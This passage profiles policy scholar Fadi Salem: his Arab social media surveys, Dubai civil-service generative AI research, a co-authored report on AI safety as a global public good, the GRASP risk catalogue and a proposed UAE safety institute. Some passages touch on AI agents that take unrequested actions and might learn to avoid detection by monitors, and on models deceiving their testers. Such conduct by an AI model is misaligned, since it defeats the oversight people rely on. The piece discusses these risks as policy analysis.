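# Fadi Salem on AI Safety as a Global Public Good and AI Policy in the Arab Region

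## From Arab social media surveys to AI in government

Fadi Salem is a Syrian scholar of public policy who directs policy research at the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government (the School), a teaching and research institution in Dubai. For about two decades he has studied how governments in the Arab region adopt digital technology, starting with online services, then social media, large stores of personal data, and lately artificial intelligence (AI). He also co-wrote a 2025 report on AI safety as a global public good.

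"Arab region" here means the Arab states, and Salem's surveys cover 22 of them. "AI governance" means the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use AI. "AI safety" is narrower and means measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. Most of Salem's earlier work is about governance, and much of it predates wide public interest in AI.

He trained as a computer engineer at the University of Aleppo and took a master's degree at the London School of Economics. The degree was in information systems management, according to the School's profile, *Dr. Fadi Salem*. He then advised senior officials on technology policy in the Executive Office of Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai, before joining the School. His Oxford doctorate in public policy came later. *Fadi Salem*, a page from St Antony's College, Oxford, gives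 2014 as the year he enrolled, when he had already been publishing regional surveys for three years.

His most prominent outside post is on the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration, whose 24 members advise the UN's Economic and Social Council on how governments are run. Its recommendations are not binding. The Secretary-General's note, *Appointment of 24 members to the Committee of Experts on Public Administration* (2025), lists Salem under Syria for a term from August 2025 to July 2029. Members serve in a personal capacity, so he represents neither Syria nor the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He also sits on the AI ethics advisory board of Dubai's digital authority, co-chairs a UNESCO alliance of public administration schools concerned with AI, and co-directs GRASP, an initiative on AI risk and safety preparedness.

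### The School and its patron

The School opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government, in cooperation with the Harvard Kennedy School and under the patronage of Sheikh Mohammed, the ruler of Dubai and prime minister of the UAE. It is now named after him. It teaches master's students, runs courses for senior officials and advises governments. In a statement from the School, its executive president, Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, said its mandate is to "equip and empower government leaders".

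Salem studies governments from inside an institution that a head of government sponsors and that teaches and writes for officials. He has still been blunt about the region as a whole. In *Social Media in the Arab World* (2012), he and Racha Mourtada, a research associate at the School and his regular co-author in those years, wrote that Arab societies had "no real civil society, limited media freedoms" and too few representative institutions. His work treats single countries a little differently. The overview of the School's *Citizen Engagement and Public Services in the Arab World* (2014), which he wrote with Mourtada and Sarah Alshaer, criticizes public services in "a majority of Arab countries" without naming them, but it names the UAE as the government behind a "first-of-its-kind" online brainstorming campaign. The regional figures are probably more trustworthy than the choice of examples.

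### The Arab Social Media Report

The School's Governance and Innovation Program, which Salem founded and directed, started the Arab Social Media Report in 2011. The first edition gave the number of Facebook users in each of the 22 Arab countries, and in Iran and Israel for comparison. Salem and Mourtada told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that Facebook use could be high even in countries that restricted it.

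The uprisings of early 2011 made the subject urgent. The second edition, the Dubai School of Government's *Civil Movements* (2011), added coverage of Twitter and Turkey and surveyed Facebook users in Egypt and Tunisia. Mourtada was the lead author, according to Al Bawaba's *Arab Facebook users reach 27.7 million*. Nearly nine in ten respondents in March 2011 were using Facebook to organise protests or spread word of them, as The National's *Facebook and Twitter key to Arab Spring uprisings* (2011) reported, and all but one of the protests called for on Facebook took place in the streets.

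People who already use Facebook are the most likely to organise there, so "nine in ten" describes those users, not Egyptians or Tunisians in general. A protest that followed a Facebook call might also have happened without one. Salem and Mourtada made this point in 2012, when they declined to claim that the pages caused the protests. They also noted that the protests could have increased Facebook use, since sign-ups in some countries grew two or three times as fast during the protests as in the same weeks a year before. Across the region, the number of Facebook users rose from 21.4 million in December 2010 to 37.9 million in December 2011.

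In the 2011 surveys, a quarter of respondents worried that the authorities could hold them to account for political views they expressed online, a finding directly relevant to Salem's later subjects. Almost 60% of respondents in Egypt and Tunisia said that the authorities' countermeasures, including cutting off the internet, had motivated them further.

The third edition, the Dubai School of Government's *The Role of Social Media in Arab Women's Empowerment*, examined the gender gap among Facebook users in the Arab region, where women made up only a third of users, compared with about half worldwide. Respondents attributed the gap mainly to social and cultural constraints, access to technology and a lack of relevant content, and less to women's education or skills. Most saw social media as a means of empowerment, though 40% thought it might also raise new concerns for women's civic participation.

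#### How the team counted

Facebook published user numbers for most countries, but not for Syria and Sudan because of US export sanctions. For Syria, the team took a figure from November 2007 and projected it forward at the growth rate of Yemen, which had similar economic and technical indicators. They then added a one-off jump for February 2011, when Syria lifted its ban on social media sites, based on what had happened in Egypt after a similar ban ended. For Sudan, they used the regional average. These estimates are reasonable but still guesses, and by the last edition the Syrian one was projected from a figure nearly ten years old.

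The team sampled 1% of all Twitter traffic, worked out users' countries from profiles and coordinates, and inferred their sex from names. In 2014 they added a correction for Saudi Arabia, where many people hid their location with virtual private networks. Salem later acknowledged in print that such experimental methods could produce measurement and coverage errors.

#### The 2014 edition: services and trust

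By the sixth edition, in June 2014, the focus had moved from protest to public services. Mourtada, Salem and Alshaer ran an online survey in all 22 countries between February and May 2014 and received 3,654 responses. About 55% strongly supported governments using social media to design and deliver services, but only 2% turned to social media first when they needed information about a service. Search engines were the first choice for 30%, and the government's own website for 27%. Most respondents (57%) had never given a government any feedback.

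The authors thought this gap between enthusiasm and use could come from low trust in governments' responsiveness. That is plausible, but the survey didn't separate trust from more ordinary causes, and the authors noted that many government bodies had no social media presence to visit. In the series' first discussion close to what people now call AI governance, they also warned that mass connectivity and tools for analysing large data sets made it easier for governments, businesses and individuals to misuse personal data.

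The sample was far from representative of the Arab population. Bayt.com, a recruitment site, helped collect the data. Three quarters of respondents who gave their sex were men, and 44% of those who gave their country lived in Egypt or Saudi Arabia. About 41% of people in the region used the internet, so an online survey could not reach most of the population.

#### The 2017 edition: citizens as data

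The seventh edition matters most for Salem's views on AI, because he wrote it alone and a notice in it marks the views as the author's. The School launched it on 5 February 2017 under the title *Social Media and the Internet of Things*, and it focused on policymaking that uses large amounts of data. The "Internet of Things" means devices, from cameras to electricity meters, that send and receive data online. In *The Arab Social Media Report 2017*, Salem (2017) asked what governments could learn about the public from such devices and from social media, and what the public would object to.

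Salem described two uses of AI. He wrote that software for analysing large data sets had begun to give governments detailed insight into people's views and behaviour, and that automated accounts, or bots, used machine learning to gather opinions and, increasingly, to change them. He thought officials in the region understood little of these technologies' potential and limits or the public's concerns about them, though he based that on observation and anecdote.

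The survey ran from September to December 2016. Close to 19,000 people took it and 5,530 completed it. Its most useful results concern how badly online traces can represent the people behind them:

- 46% had more than one account on at least one platform.
- 15% admitted to giving false personal information, most often a false name.
- 44% had closed or abandoned an account during the year.

If a ministry uses software to learn from social media posts what young women think of a new bus fare, someone with two accounts is counted twice and someone who gave a false age is put in the wrong group. Salem concluded that social media data can mislead even in a country where 90% of people use the platforms, and that officials have to correct for this before they use the data to make policy. The 15% figure is likely an undercount, since it relies on people admitting their dishonesty.

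Fear and tact distort the data further. Gulf News' *Should social media data influence policy making in the region* reported from the same survey that 58% of respondents used social media to comment on government policies or services, but only 29% spoke openly when they were unhappy with a policy, and about a quarter censored themselves. A system that scores public mood from posts would therefore tend to overestimate contentment, and the error would be worst where people are most afraid. Salem's data support that inference, although he didn't test any such system.

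Respondents were again mostly male (69%), urban (81%) and, by design, online. The exclusion of people who are offline matters less now that more people use the internet. *Social Media Use, Trust, and Surveillance in the Arab Region*, an analysis of the 2024–2025 Arab Opinion Index, puts internet use at 82%. It also reports heavy reliance on social media for information alongside growing concerns, so the unease that Salem measured has persisted even as platforms and habits have changed since 2016.

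### From the public's data to the government's own AI

Later in 2017 Salem published a companion study, *The Arab World Online 2017*, with a larger sample of 19,869 people and a wider subject. In the introduction, Salem (2017) wrote that governments and businesses across the region were already using AI on an industrial scale. His survey couldn't have tested this claim, because it asked individuals about their own online lives. He also warned that earlier waves of enthusiasm for new technology had left policymakers rushing to write rules afterwards.

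In the survey, 76% of respondents considered online consultation on public policy important, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Over 460 million internet devices in the Arab world*. About three quarters had experienced at least one cyber threat, such as a virus, a scam or harassment, in the previous two years, as Al Bawaba's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government Releases Arab World Online 2017 Report* noted, and few Arab countries had forward-looking policies in place.

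The School later built up a programme on AI, the AI Governance Initiative, which the Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum Knowledge Foundation credits Salem with founding. Salem listed the current projects at a panel in December 2024, whose transcript Digital Watch published as *WS #100 Integrating the Global South in Global AI Governance* (2024). They included a survey of AI companies in ten countries, a mapping of global AI risks, ethics training, and a study of generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) in the public workforce.

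#### What Dubai's civil servants do with generative AI

In April 2025, Shaer, Subramani and Salem published *Generative AI Adoption amongst Dubai Government Employees*, a workforce study conducted with the Dubai Government Human Resources Department. They surveyed 2,480 employees in 34 government entities and interviewed the chief AI officers of five of them. The study covered officials in one city, whereas the earlier surveys covered the public in 22 countries.

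Abdulla reported in *33% of Dubai government jobs at risk from AI* (2025) that 64% of the employees already used generative AI. They used it mostly for modest tasks such as drafting emails, supporting research and writing content. While 94% were optimistic about its effects, 55% worried about losing jobs to it, so at least about half felt both.

The main finding was that about 33% of Dubai government jobs have a high exposure to generative AI. Exposure means how much of a job's work the software could do, not how many people will lose their jobs. Clerical support workers were the most exposed group, and the estimate was that AI could take over 24% of their tasks with the tools of early 2025. That share has probably risen since then because the tools have improved.

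The optimism warrants some caution, because staff had a reason to sound enthusiastic in a survey that their government's personnel department helped run. The sample size is also unclear, since Kumar reported 1,530 respondents in *Dubai: 94% of government staff back generative AI*, while the School's page for *Generative AI Adoption amongst Dubai Government Employees* (2025) lists more than 2,400. Perhaps only some employees answered the questions on attitudes, in which case the 94% is based on the smaller number.

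Channel Post MEA's *94% of Dubai Government Staff Optimistic About Generative AI in the Workplace* lists the main complaints as inaccurate answers, biased output, data privacy and uneven performance. According to a People Matters headline, 40% of staff did not know about ethical use. Since 64% already used the tools, some employees, possibly many, were using AI on government work without knowing the rules for it.

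Much of this had already appeared in Salem's research. In 2014 he and his co-authors named a lack of training among government employees as one of the top obstacles to dealing with citizens over social media. Eleven years later, training was again the leading recommendation, although the technology was different and the city was one of the richest and most digitally ambitious in the region. Privacy also remained a concern, which had widened since 2017 from what governments might collect from citizens' accounts to include what officials might paste into a chatbot.

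#### Training people to assess AI

The School's most practical response is to teach the CertifAIEd programme of the IEEE, an international engineers' association that also writes technical standards. Participants learn to judge an AI system against criteria for privacy, transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias (a system's tendency to treat some groups worse than others). According to the School's *IEEE CertifAIEd Assessor Training*, completing the course is a first step towards recognition as an authorised assessor. Salem himself is a lead assessor.

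The School announced that the first group, in May 2023, consisted of 25 specialists from 12 government and private bodies in the UAE. Another round, which the School (2025) developed with the UAE government's AI office, followed from 26 to 30 May 2025. The result worth having would be an agency changing, delaying or withdrawing an AI system because a trained assessor found a fault in it, but only headcounts are available, and they are no evidence of that.

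By January 2026 the idea that governments should build institutions before launching AI pilots had entered public discussion in the UAE. An opinion article in The National (2026) held that citizens must know when and how public bodies use AI, and cited the Dubai AI Seal, a certification scheme, as part of the country's approach. It also cited the Arab Public Management Report for the view that the governments that moved fastest had invested in data governance, cybersecurity and institutional readiness rather than simply launching the most pilots. This agrees with what Salem and his colleagues found among Dubai's employees. However, the article is not an official count of the AI systems that Arab governments run or of how many have passed an independent check.

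## The 2025 report on AI safety as a global public good

Most of Salem's research is about how governments use digital technology, but *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, is about who will pay to make AI safe when people benefit from safety whether or not they paid for it. The report examines whether the economic idea of a public good could help, and compares AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

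Salem is thirteenth in the list of 16 authors and the only one at an institution in the Arab region. Most of the others work in Britain, France, the United States or China. The authors say that, because there are so many of them, authorship "does not imply agreement with every point made". Nothing in the text shows who wrote which passage, so this section attributes the claims below, including those about poorer countries, to all the authors jointly.

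The report came out at an awkward time, on 11 March 2025, a month after governments met in Paris for a summit on AI. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the final declaration contained no substantial commitments on safety, and the US and the UK still rejected it.

### Public goods and free riders

Economists sort goods by two tests: whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether anyone can keep others out. Blomquist and colleagues give examples of all four combinations at the international level:

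| | Owners can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

AI safety fits the bottom right corner only in part. Computing power, money and skilled researchers are scarce, and whoever controls them can withhold them. The knowledge they produce spreads more easily, partly because AI researchers have usually published their work openly. The 2025 report therefore separates the good itself, a world in which AI systems do not cause serious harm, from the tools for supplying it. The US could keep a testing tool secret, for example, but it could not stop Jordan from benefiting if that tool prevented a disaster that would have crossed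 borders.

The argument is weaker for harm that stays in one place. The report counts bias and privacy violations as safety problems, but if a city fixes a biased hiring system, the benefit goes mostly to people who apply for jobs there, so the city has a good reason to pay for the repair itself.

The authors expect countries and companies to spend too little on safety when harm does cross borders, because each can benefit from what the others spend. In an invented example, a safety measure costs 4 and is worth 1 to each of ten countries, or 10 in total. The ten together should want it, but a country that pays alone spends 4 to gain 1, so nobody pays. If all ten split the bill, each would pay 0.4 and come out 0.6 ahead, but any one of them would do better still by free-riding, which means letting the other nine pay.

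Suppose that one of the ten gains 5 from the measure. It pays the 4 and is still ahead by 1, and the other nine benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues call this a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and suggest that great powers might play that member's role in AI safety. A great power could set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect everyone else as a by-product.

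The large country would probably still buy too little. If a further measure also costs 4 and is worth 3 to the large country and 1 to each of the others, its total value is 12, but again nobody pays because no single country gains as much as the measure costs.

Rivalry makes this worse. The authors warn that great powers acting alone may set off a race, and they describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each state limits its spending on safety because it fears that competitors will spend the money on offensive AI or economic advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes free-riding, in which a state is content to let others pay, from racing, in which a state fears that paying will make it fall behind. If the large country in the example also lost 2 in competitive position by paying, its gain of 1 would become a loss of 1 and it would stop paying. Sharing the cost solves free-riding,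 but a racing state also needs some assurance that its rivals are holding back too.

The debate over slowing AI development could test Blomquist and colleagues' argument, though they do not apply it there. A company that postpones training a model to work on safety loses revenue and perhaps its lead, while its rivals share any reduction in catastrophic risk. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan (of the Carnegie Endowment, and also one of the 16) and Zhuang found Chinese technology and policy communities sceptical of calls for a slowdown but not dismissive, much like their American counterparts. Free-riding would produce that reaction, but so would fear of losing a race or doubt that the danger is real. A company slowing down alone would be better evidence, because it would show either that a single developer can benefit enough from safety to justify providing it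 alone, as in a privileged group, or that the developer had motives other than gain.

### Four statements and what they call the public good

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had already called AI safety a global public good in a 2023 statement from Oxford. Blomquist and colleagues compare four texts from 2024 and find that the phrase "global public good" refers to different things in them.

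The best known, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), came from a meeting in Venice. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, likened IDAIS meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped bring about arms control treaties. The participants in Venice called for emergency agreements between states, for developers to prove their most capable systems safe before release, and for research on how to verify such claims. They wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for the research through funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The version that Gardels printed set the target at a third. If the free-rider argument is right, voluntary contributions are unlikely to raise that much.

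Later that month, as Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, reported, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after a meeting at the UN. The other two texts are a Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 and the UN's AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*. Blomquist and colleagues read the four as follows:

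| Text | The public good | Main way to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Venice | Safety protocols and methods of verification | Verification and emergency response |
| Manhattan Declaration | Scientific knowledge of AI | Research cooperation |
| Shanghai report | The capability to govern AI | Coordination among governments and other groups |
| UN advisory body | Several layers, from knowledge to infrastructure | Building institutions, above all in developing countries |

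These readings simplify the originals slightly. The Manhattan Declaration's third point is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good", which refers to AI itself rather than knowledge about it. The UN body used the phrase in its summary to mean pooled scientific knowledge, a narrower sense than the one in the table.

Calling AI a public good commits a government to spreading the technology, while calling AI *safety* a public good commits it to paying for limits on that technology. In a 2026 commentary on global AI governance, Jiang Tianjiao listed China's public goods as including 5,000 training places for developing countries and a set of AI cooperation centres, one of them with the League of Arab States. These may well be useful to Arab governments, but they are mostly offers of AI, and accepting all of them would not necessarily make a country safer.

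Two of the authors, Kai Jia and Jing Zhao, helped write the Shanghai report, and a third, Brian Tse, signed the Manhattan Declaration. Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation concerned with AI safety. At a forum it held in Shanghai in July 2024, Sheehan argued for "safety in parallel" ahead of "safety by agreement". He meant that Chinese and American experts should first compare good practice, since their leaders might find a deal too hard to reach. That approach relies on each country finding safety worth its own money, so it works best where there is a privileged group.

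Perhaps because of these ties, the authors don't choose among the four candidates. They add three more, which participants proposed at a workshop on the paper in December 2024: human agency, meaning people's power to make real choices about their lives; a shared stock of safety knowledge; and AI systems that serve the public. The authors call three of the seven promising: human agency, shared safety knowledge, and the capability to govern AI. Human agency is probably the hardest of these to measure, though its loss would affect everyone.

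### Sum, weakest link and best effort

Countries' separate efforts can combine to produce global safety in three ways, and the right place to spend money depends on which one applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three countries have safety levels of 8, 5 and 2.

If the sum counts, the world's level is 15. The authors cite the campaign against ozone-depleting chemicals as a precedent, which needed cuts from both producing and consuming countries. For AI, they suggest shared standards for assessing safety. Many countries would have to join, or developers could move to wherever the rules are lightest.

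If the weakest link determines the level, the level is 2. Disease control works like this, because an outbreak that one country misses can reach all the others. For AI, this would mean basic monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy it.

If only the best effort counts, the level is 8. A breakthrough in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended) would help everyone once one team made it.

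If the country at 2 gains one point of safety, the weakest-link level rises to 3 and the best effort stays at 8. If the country at 8 gains the point instead, the best effort rises to 9 and the weakest link stays at 2. The sum rises to 16 in both cases. Free-riding is a serious problem when safety depends on the sum, but when it depends on the best effort, one rich and interested country may be enough. When safety depends on the weakest link, a country cannot rely on others' efforts to make up for its own neglect, and the usual obstacle is that the weakest country lacks the means to do more.

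Blomquist and colleagues seem right that different parts of AI safety follow different patterns. The patterns also depend on one another, since even a very good verification method protects nobody in a country whose regulators don't know about it. GRASP, an initiative that Salem co-directs, aims to spread that kind of knowledge. The weakest-link case is the strongest argument for giving countries without leading AI companies, including most of the Arab region, a place in the discussion.

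### Who is responsible and who pays

The authors raise most of the objections to their own framework. One is that the companies and states building the most advanced AI, which many people now hold responsible for its safety, may feel less responsible if safety becomes everyone's duty. The authors answer that efforts should start locally, with clear responsibility at each level, and that international agreements should be kept for problems that need them. They point out that the US improved its nuclear safety after the accident at Three Mile Island, and that those improvements later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in a similar way.

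The authors partly acknowledge a weakness in this answer. In their examples, rules followed accidents and contamination. But they write elsewhere that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be far harder with advanced AI, and that the chance to correct mistakes may disappear. Starting locally therefore suits faults that show up early and do limited damage much better than it suits a single catastrophic failure.

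Postcolonial critics of climate policy raise another objection. They argue that the powerful can use apparently neutral international rules to control others. Calling a good "global" can make everyone equally responsible for a problem that a few created. The authors quote a sociology volume edited by Dunlap and Brulle, according to which the countries of the global North have used more than three times their share of the atmosphere, while the poorest tenth of humanity has produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. They also cite a complaint from the debate over COVID-19 vaccines that economists invoke public goods to repair markets, which draws attention away from people's rights and unequal access.

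Poorer countries also worry, more immediately, that safety requirements could slow their access to AI and to the growth it might bring. Blomquist and colleagues reject some people's argument that safe AI will eventually make every economy rich enough for this not to matter, because countries without a say now could miss both the early benefits and the decisions that follow. The UN's AI Advisory Body had counted 118 countries, mainly in the global South, that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

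The authors cite as a precedent "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle of the UN climate convention. Every country shares the duty to act, but those that did more to cause the problem and can better afford the remedy do more. For AI this might mean that all countries report serious incidents, while only those with leading developers pay for expensive testing. The authors do not work out any such division. The principle would, however, have roughly the same countries pay as the privileged-group argument does, because they bear more responsibility rather than because paying serves their interests. If that is right, demands for fairness need not conflict with demands for results over who pays. They could still conflict over who writes the rules, since a great power that pays for standards out of self-interest will want to write them too.

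The authors offer least on private companies. A company that must pay for its own safety discoveries and then share them may make fewer of them. The authors call for incentives that sustain private investment while serving everyone, but leave the design of those incentives to later research.

### The safety-capability paradox

The Venice participants wanted states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that the two can be separated so cleanly. Safety work can make AI more capable, and some of it requires highly capable AI. They call this the "safety-capability paradox". For instance, a better understanding of a model's inner workings may help people both supervise it and build a more powerful successor. A state that shares such work could therefore help a rival build more capable AI.

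They think that some work is clearly separable from advances in capability:

- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory output;
- tests of safety properties;
- company procedures, such as plans for responding to incidents;
- tools for auditing and explaining what a system does;
- basic controls, such as shutdown mechanisms and limits on access.

The report's entangled category includes technical research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), evaluations that need sophisticated AI reasoning, reliability improvements, and methods for supervising AI too capable for people to check unaided.

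The two lists are not consistently separated, since evaluations appear on both. The authors use interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as their main example of entanglement, yet their conclusions include interpretability tools among the work that developers could credibly separate. Sorting individual results would be more accurate than sorting whole fields. A competitor gains very little from a finding that a particular model deceives its testers, but it can use a general technique for making models more reliable to improve its own product.

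The paradox creates a risk of "safety-washing", in which a developer presents a capability advance as a contribution to safety. The authors suggest using trusted intermediaries for results that are risky to publish, or disclosing the principle without the sensitive details. They also suggest that countries with advanced AI that are not in a rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", but they concede that the states now leading are competing with one another.

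*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, offers a more hopeful view. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. It recommends cooperation on certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations, because these give a competitor minimal advantage. These areas overlap a good deal with the separable list, so the paradox seems to leave real room for sharing. The entangled work is harder to share, and it includes the alignment research that the safety of the most advanced systems may depend on.

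### A research agenda and its reception

Blomquist and colleagues say that they are not advocating specific policies. They end with open questions under seven headings, which range from the minimum safety that everyone should be able to count on to ways of telling real safety gains from safety-washing. One question is how far calling something a global public good has ever led to collective action. The value of the approach depends on the answer, and their comparisons are discouraging, since they cite both climate change and COVID-19 vaccines as cases in which the world supplied too little of a public good. Even so, they close by calling for AI safety to be treated as "a fundamental public good requiring coordinated global action", which is firmer than the analysis before it.

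The report has drawn few direct responses. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists it in an online catalogue, and it seems to have drawn no criticism. Related ideas have appeared since, but there is no sign that they came from the report. The closest link is through Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the 16, who co-led a framework for AI safety that the World Internet Conference (2025), an international organisation based in Beijing, released that November. The framework's text, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), argues that no country can meet global challenges alone and that cooperation is therefore "the most rational choice". The free-rider argument shows why that does not follow. In the ten-country example, cooperation is best for the ten together, but each country still does better by letting the other nine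 pay.

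## A catalogue of safety tools and the case for a UAE safety institute

The School's own work on AI safety in 2025 was more practical. It launched GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness), an online catalogue that matches AI risks to tools for reducing them. In July it also proposed that the UAE set up an AI safety institute, a body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Salem co-directs GRASP, but there is no record of whether he contributed to the proposal.

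### From Project SAFE to GRASP

GRASP began at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that merged its work with the OECD's in mid-2024. The G7 had asked GPAI for practical projects on generative AI, and it responded with Safety and Assurance of Generative AI, or SAFE. Half of SAFE studied safety institutes and their international network, and produced GPAI's *Assuring AI in 2025* (2025). The other half set out to list the world's AI safety tools, and the School expanded it into GRASP.

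*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) lists three funders: the School, GPAI's support centre in Tokyo, and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, led the research, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance contributed to it. GPAI had planned the work before the merger, so the member governments did not vote on the result, and it does not have their official backing.

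Hodes and Corruble wrote the report and credit Salem and Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie of CeSIA with leading "project support". St Antony's College lists Salem as co-director of GRASP, while the School's profile, *Cyrus Hodes*, describes Hodes as GRASP's leader. Hodes is also a former adviser to the UAE's AI minister and a partner in a fund that invests in responsible AI. Nothing suggests that these roles have influenced the catalogue's entries. But *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's AI website, recommends the catalogue to start-ups and investors as a guide to the market, and they would want to know whether anyone running the catalogue has invested in a product it lists.

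The School launched GRASP in Paris on 9 February 2025, at an event called AI Safety Connect, just before the governments' summit there.

### How the catalogue matches risks to tools

The researchers started with academic papers, company reports and existing lists of risks, including a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). CeSIA designed the classification and automated part of the search. *AI safety solutions mapping* gives eight areas of risk:

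- discrimination and toxic output
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious or criminal use
- wider social, economic and environmental harm
- system failures and limitations
- loss of control
- races to build advanced AI

Within each area the team divided broad risks into narrower ones and wrote an article on each. A risk article defines the danger, explains what drives it and links to possible solutions. A solution article explains how a method works, where people have used it and what its limitations are. A third type covers solutions that are still under development. Users can filter the results by tags for the kind of harm, the type of AI and whether the problem arises before or after release.

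Hodes and Corruble use "solution" very broadly, to include tools, techniques, policies and research directions. The term covers both software that a ministry could install immediately and research that has not yet produced anything usable.

The research team writes the entries. Outsiders can email corrections and suggestions, which experts review before any are added. The reviewers include people from GPAI, Mila in Montreal and the American research organisation RAND.

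Suppose a health ministry wants an AI agent to manage hospital appointments, and an official worries that it will take actions nobody asked for. The official would look under loss of control, where the catalogue describes two kinds of tool. Monitoring systems check the agent continuously for anomalies, and containment systems can automatically cut it off when its behaviour looks worrying. Containment depends on monitoring, since it won't be triggered if the monitor misses the problem. For discrimination, the catalogue lists audit frameworks and monitoring while the system runs.

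The official now knows what to ask a supplier for. The harder questions are how often the monitor misses something, how much damage an agent can do before the system isolates it, and whether a capable agent could learn to avoid detection.

### Whether a listed tool works

Hodes and Corruble promise assessments of effectiveness wherever evidence exists, but elsewhere they write that the catalogue "primarily catalogs available solutions" and advise users to consult experts before choosing one. *AI safety solutions mapping* goes much further and claims that the method "guarantees" access to the most effective solutions.

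A listing in the catalogue is weak evidence that a method works, though it is good evidence that the method exists. A reviewer can confirm that an article describes a monitoring system accurately without running the system.

This matters because Hodes and Corruble want policymakers to treat risks with few listed solutions as funding priorities. Suppose one risk has ten listed tools that each stop 5% of incidents, and another has a single tool that stops 95%. The ten tools together stop at most half of incidents, but an official who counted entries would fund the second risk, where only 5% of incidents remain. An empty category can also mislead, because it may only mean that nobody has written the article yet.

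The catalogue is small enough to make that a real possibility. At the launch, IT Edge News reported more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions, but a month later Hodes and Corruble counted about 80 articles on risks and solutions together. Both counts can be right if a single article covers several solutions. The report was also published with a placeholder instead of the catalogue's web address.

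No newer count seems to be public. The School's page on the project, *Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness*, gives no number of entries or users, so GRASP's size and use in 2026 are unknown. Hodes and Corruble had made the update schedule dependent on funding. No regulator is on record as having chosen a better safeguard because of the catalogue, and one such case would be stronger evidence of its value than a large number of visitors.

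GRASP also has a competitor from MIT, whose repository it built on. Hodes and Corruble thought their catalogue stood out because it linked risks to solutions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that now links risks to mitigations too, along with governance documents and a record of real incidents. The incident record is an advantage because it lets officials see which dangers have already hurt people.

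GRASP would be far more useful if each entry gave test results, including who ran the test, on which model and when. Hodes and Corruble planned to add measures of effectiveness, but someone has to produce them first, and a safety institute could do that work.

### The School's case for an institute

*A Strategic AI Safety Imperative* (2025), a policy brief from the School, argues that a UAE safety institute is "an urgent national priority". The School lists no author for the brief, so the argument is the School's, and Salem's own view of it is unknown.

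The brief followed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Under this deal, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is to build a 10-square-mile data centre campus with American firms, according to Digital Watch's *UAE to host world’s biggest AI site outside the US*. The campus is to have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The School puts the agreed investment in AI infrastructure at $150 billion and says the site could serve nearly half the world's population.

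The School thinks that a country that hosts so much computing power has a duty to help secure it. It also thinks the UAE has three advantages: strong cybersecurity, a position as a "trusted partner to competing AI powers", and very large state investments through G42 and the investment firm MGX. Finally, the partnership obliges the UAE to protect American technology, above all by preventing diversion, in which advanced chips reach users Washington has not approved. An institute would help the country meet that obligation and protect what the School describes as $1 trillion of investment in new technologies.

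The School proposes that the institute research the security of advanced AI, work on ways to verify that people are following the rules, and coordinate internationally. It hopes that the UAE will eventually become a centre for cross-border safety standards.

The infrastructure argument is only half convincing. A data centre that serves billions of people needs protection from theft and sabotage, but whether a model deceives its users or helps a criminal depends mostly on the company that trained it. Owning the data centre gives an institute no right to examine the model. A large investment might, because an investor can ask for testing access in return. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes MGX as a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for American data centres.

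The UAE's claim to be trusted by rival powers is weaker. In *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026), Ray, Pan and Brens write that American pressure over G42's Chinese ties led the company's chief executive to say in 2023 that the UAE "cannot work with both sides". G42 reportedly sold its Chinese holdings and removed Huawei equipment from its data centres. Lunate, a separate company with the same chairman, then took over G42's China fund. Members of Congress still worried in 2024 that American technology could leak to China.

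Trust probably depends on what the two sides can share. GRASP could work with a Beijing institute because it deals mainly with published knowledge. An institute that tested confidential American models could share much less with Chinese colleagues, and anything it did to reassure Washington could make it less credible in Beijing.

### An inspector whose owner is an investor

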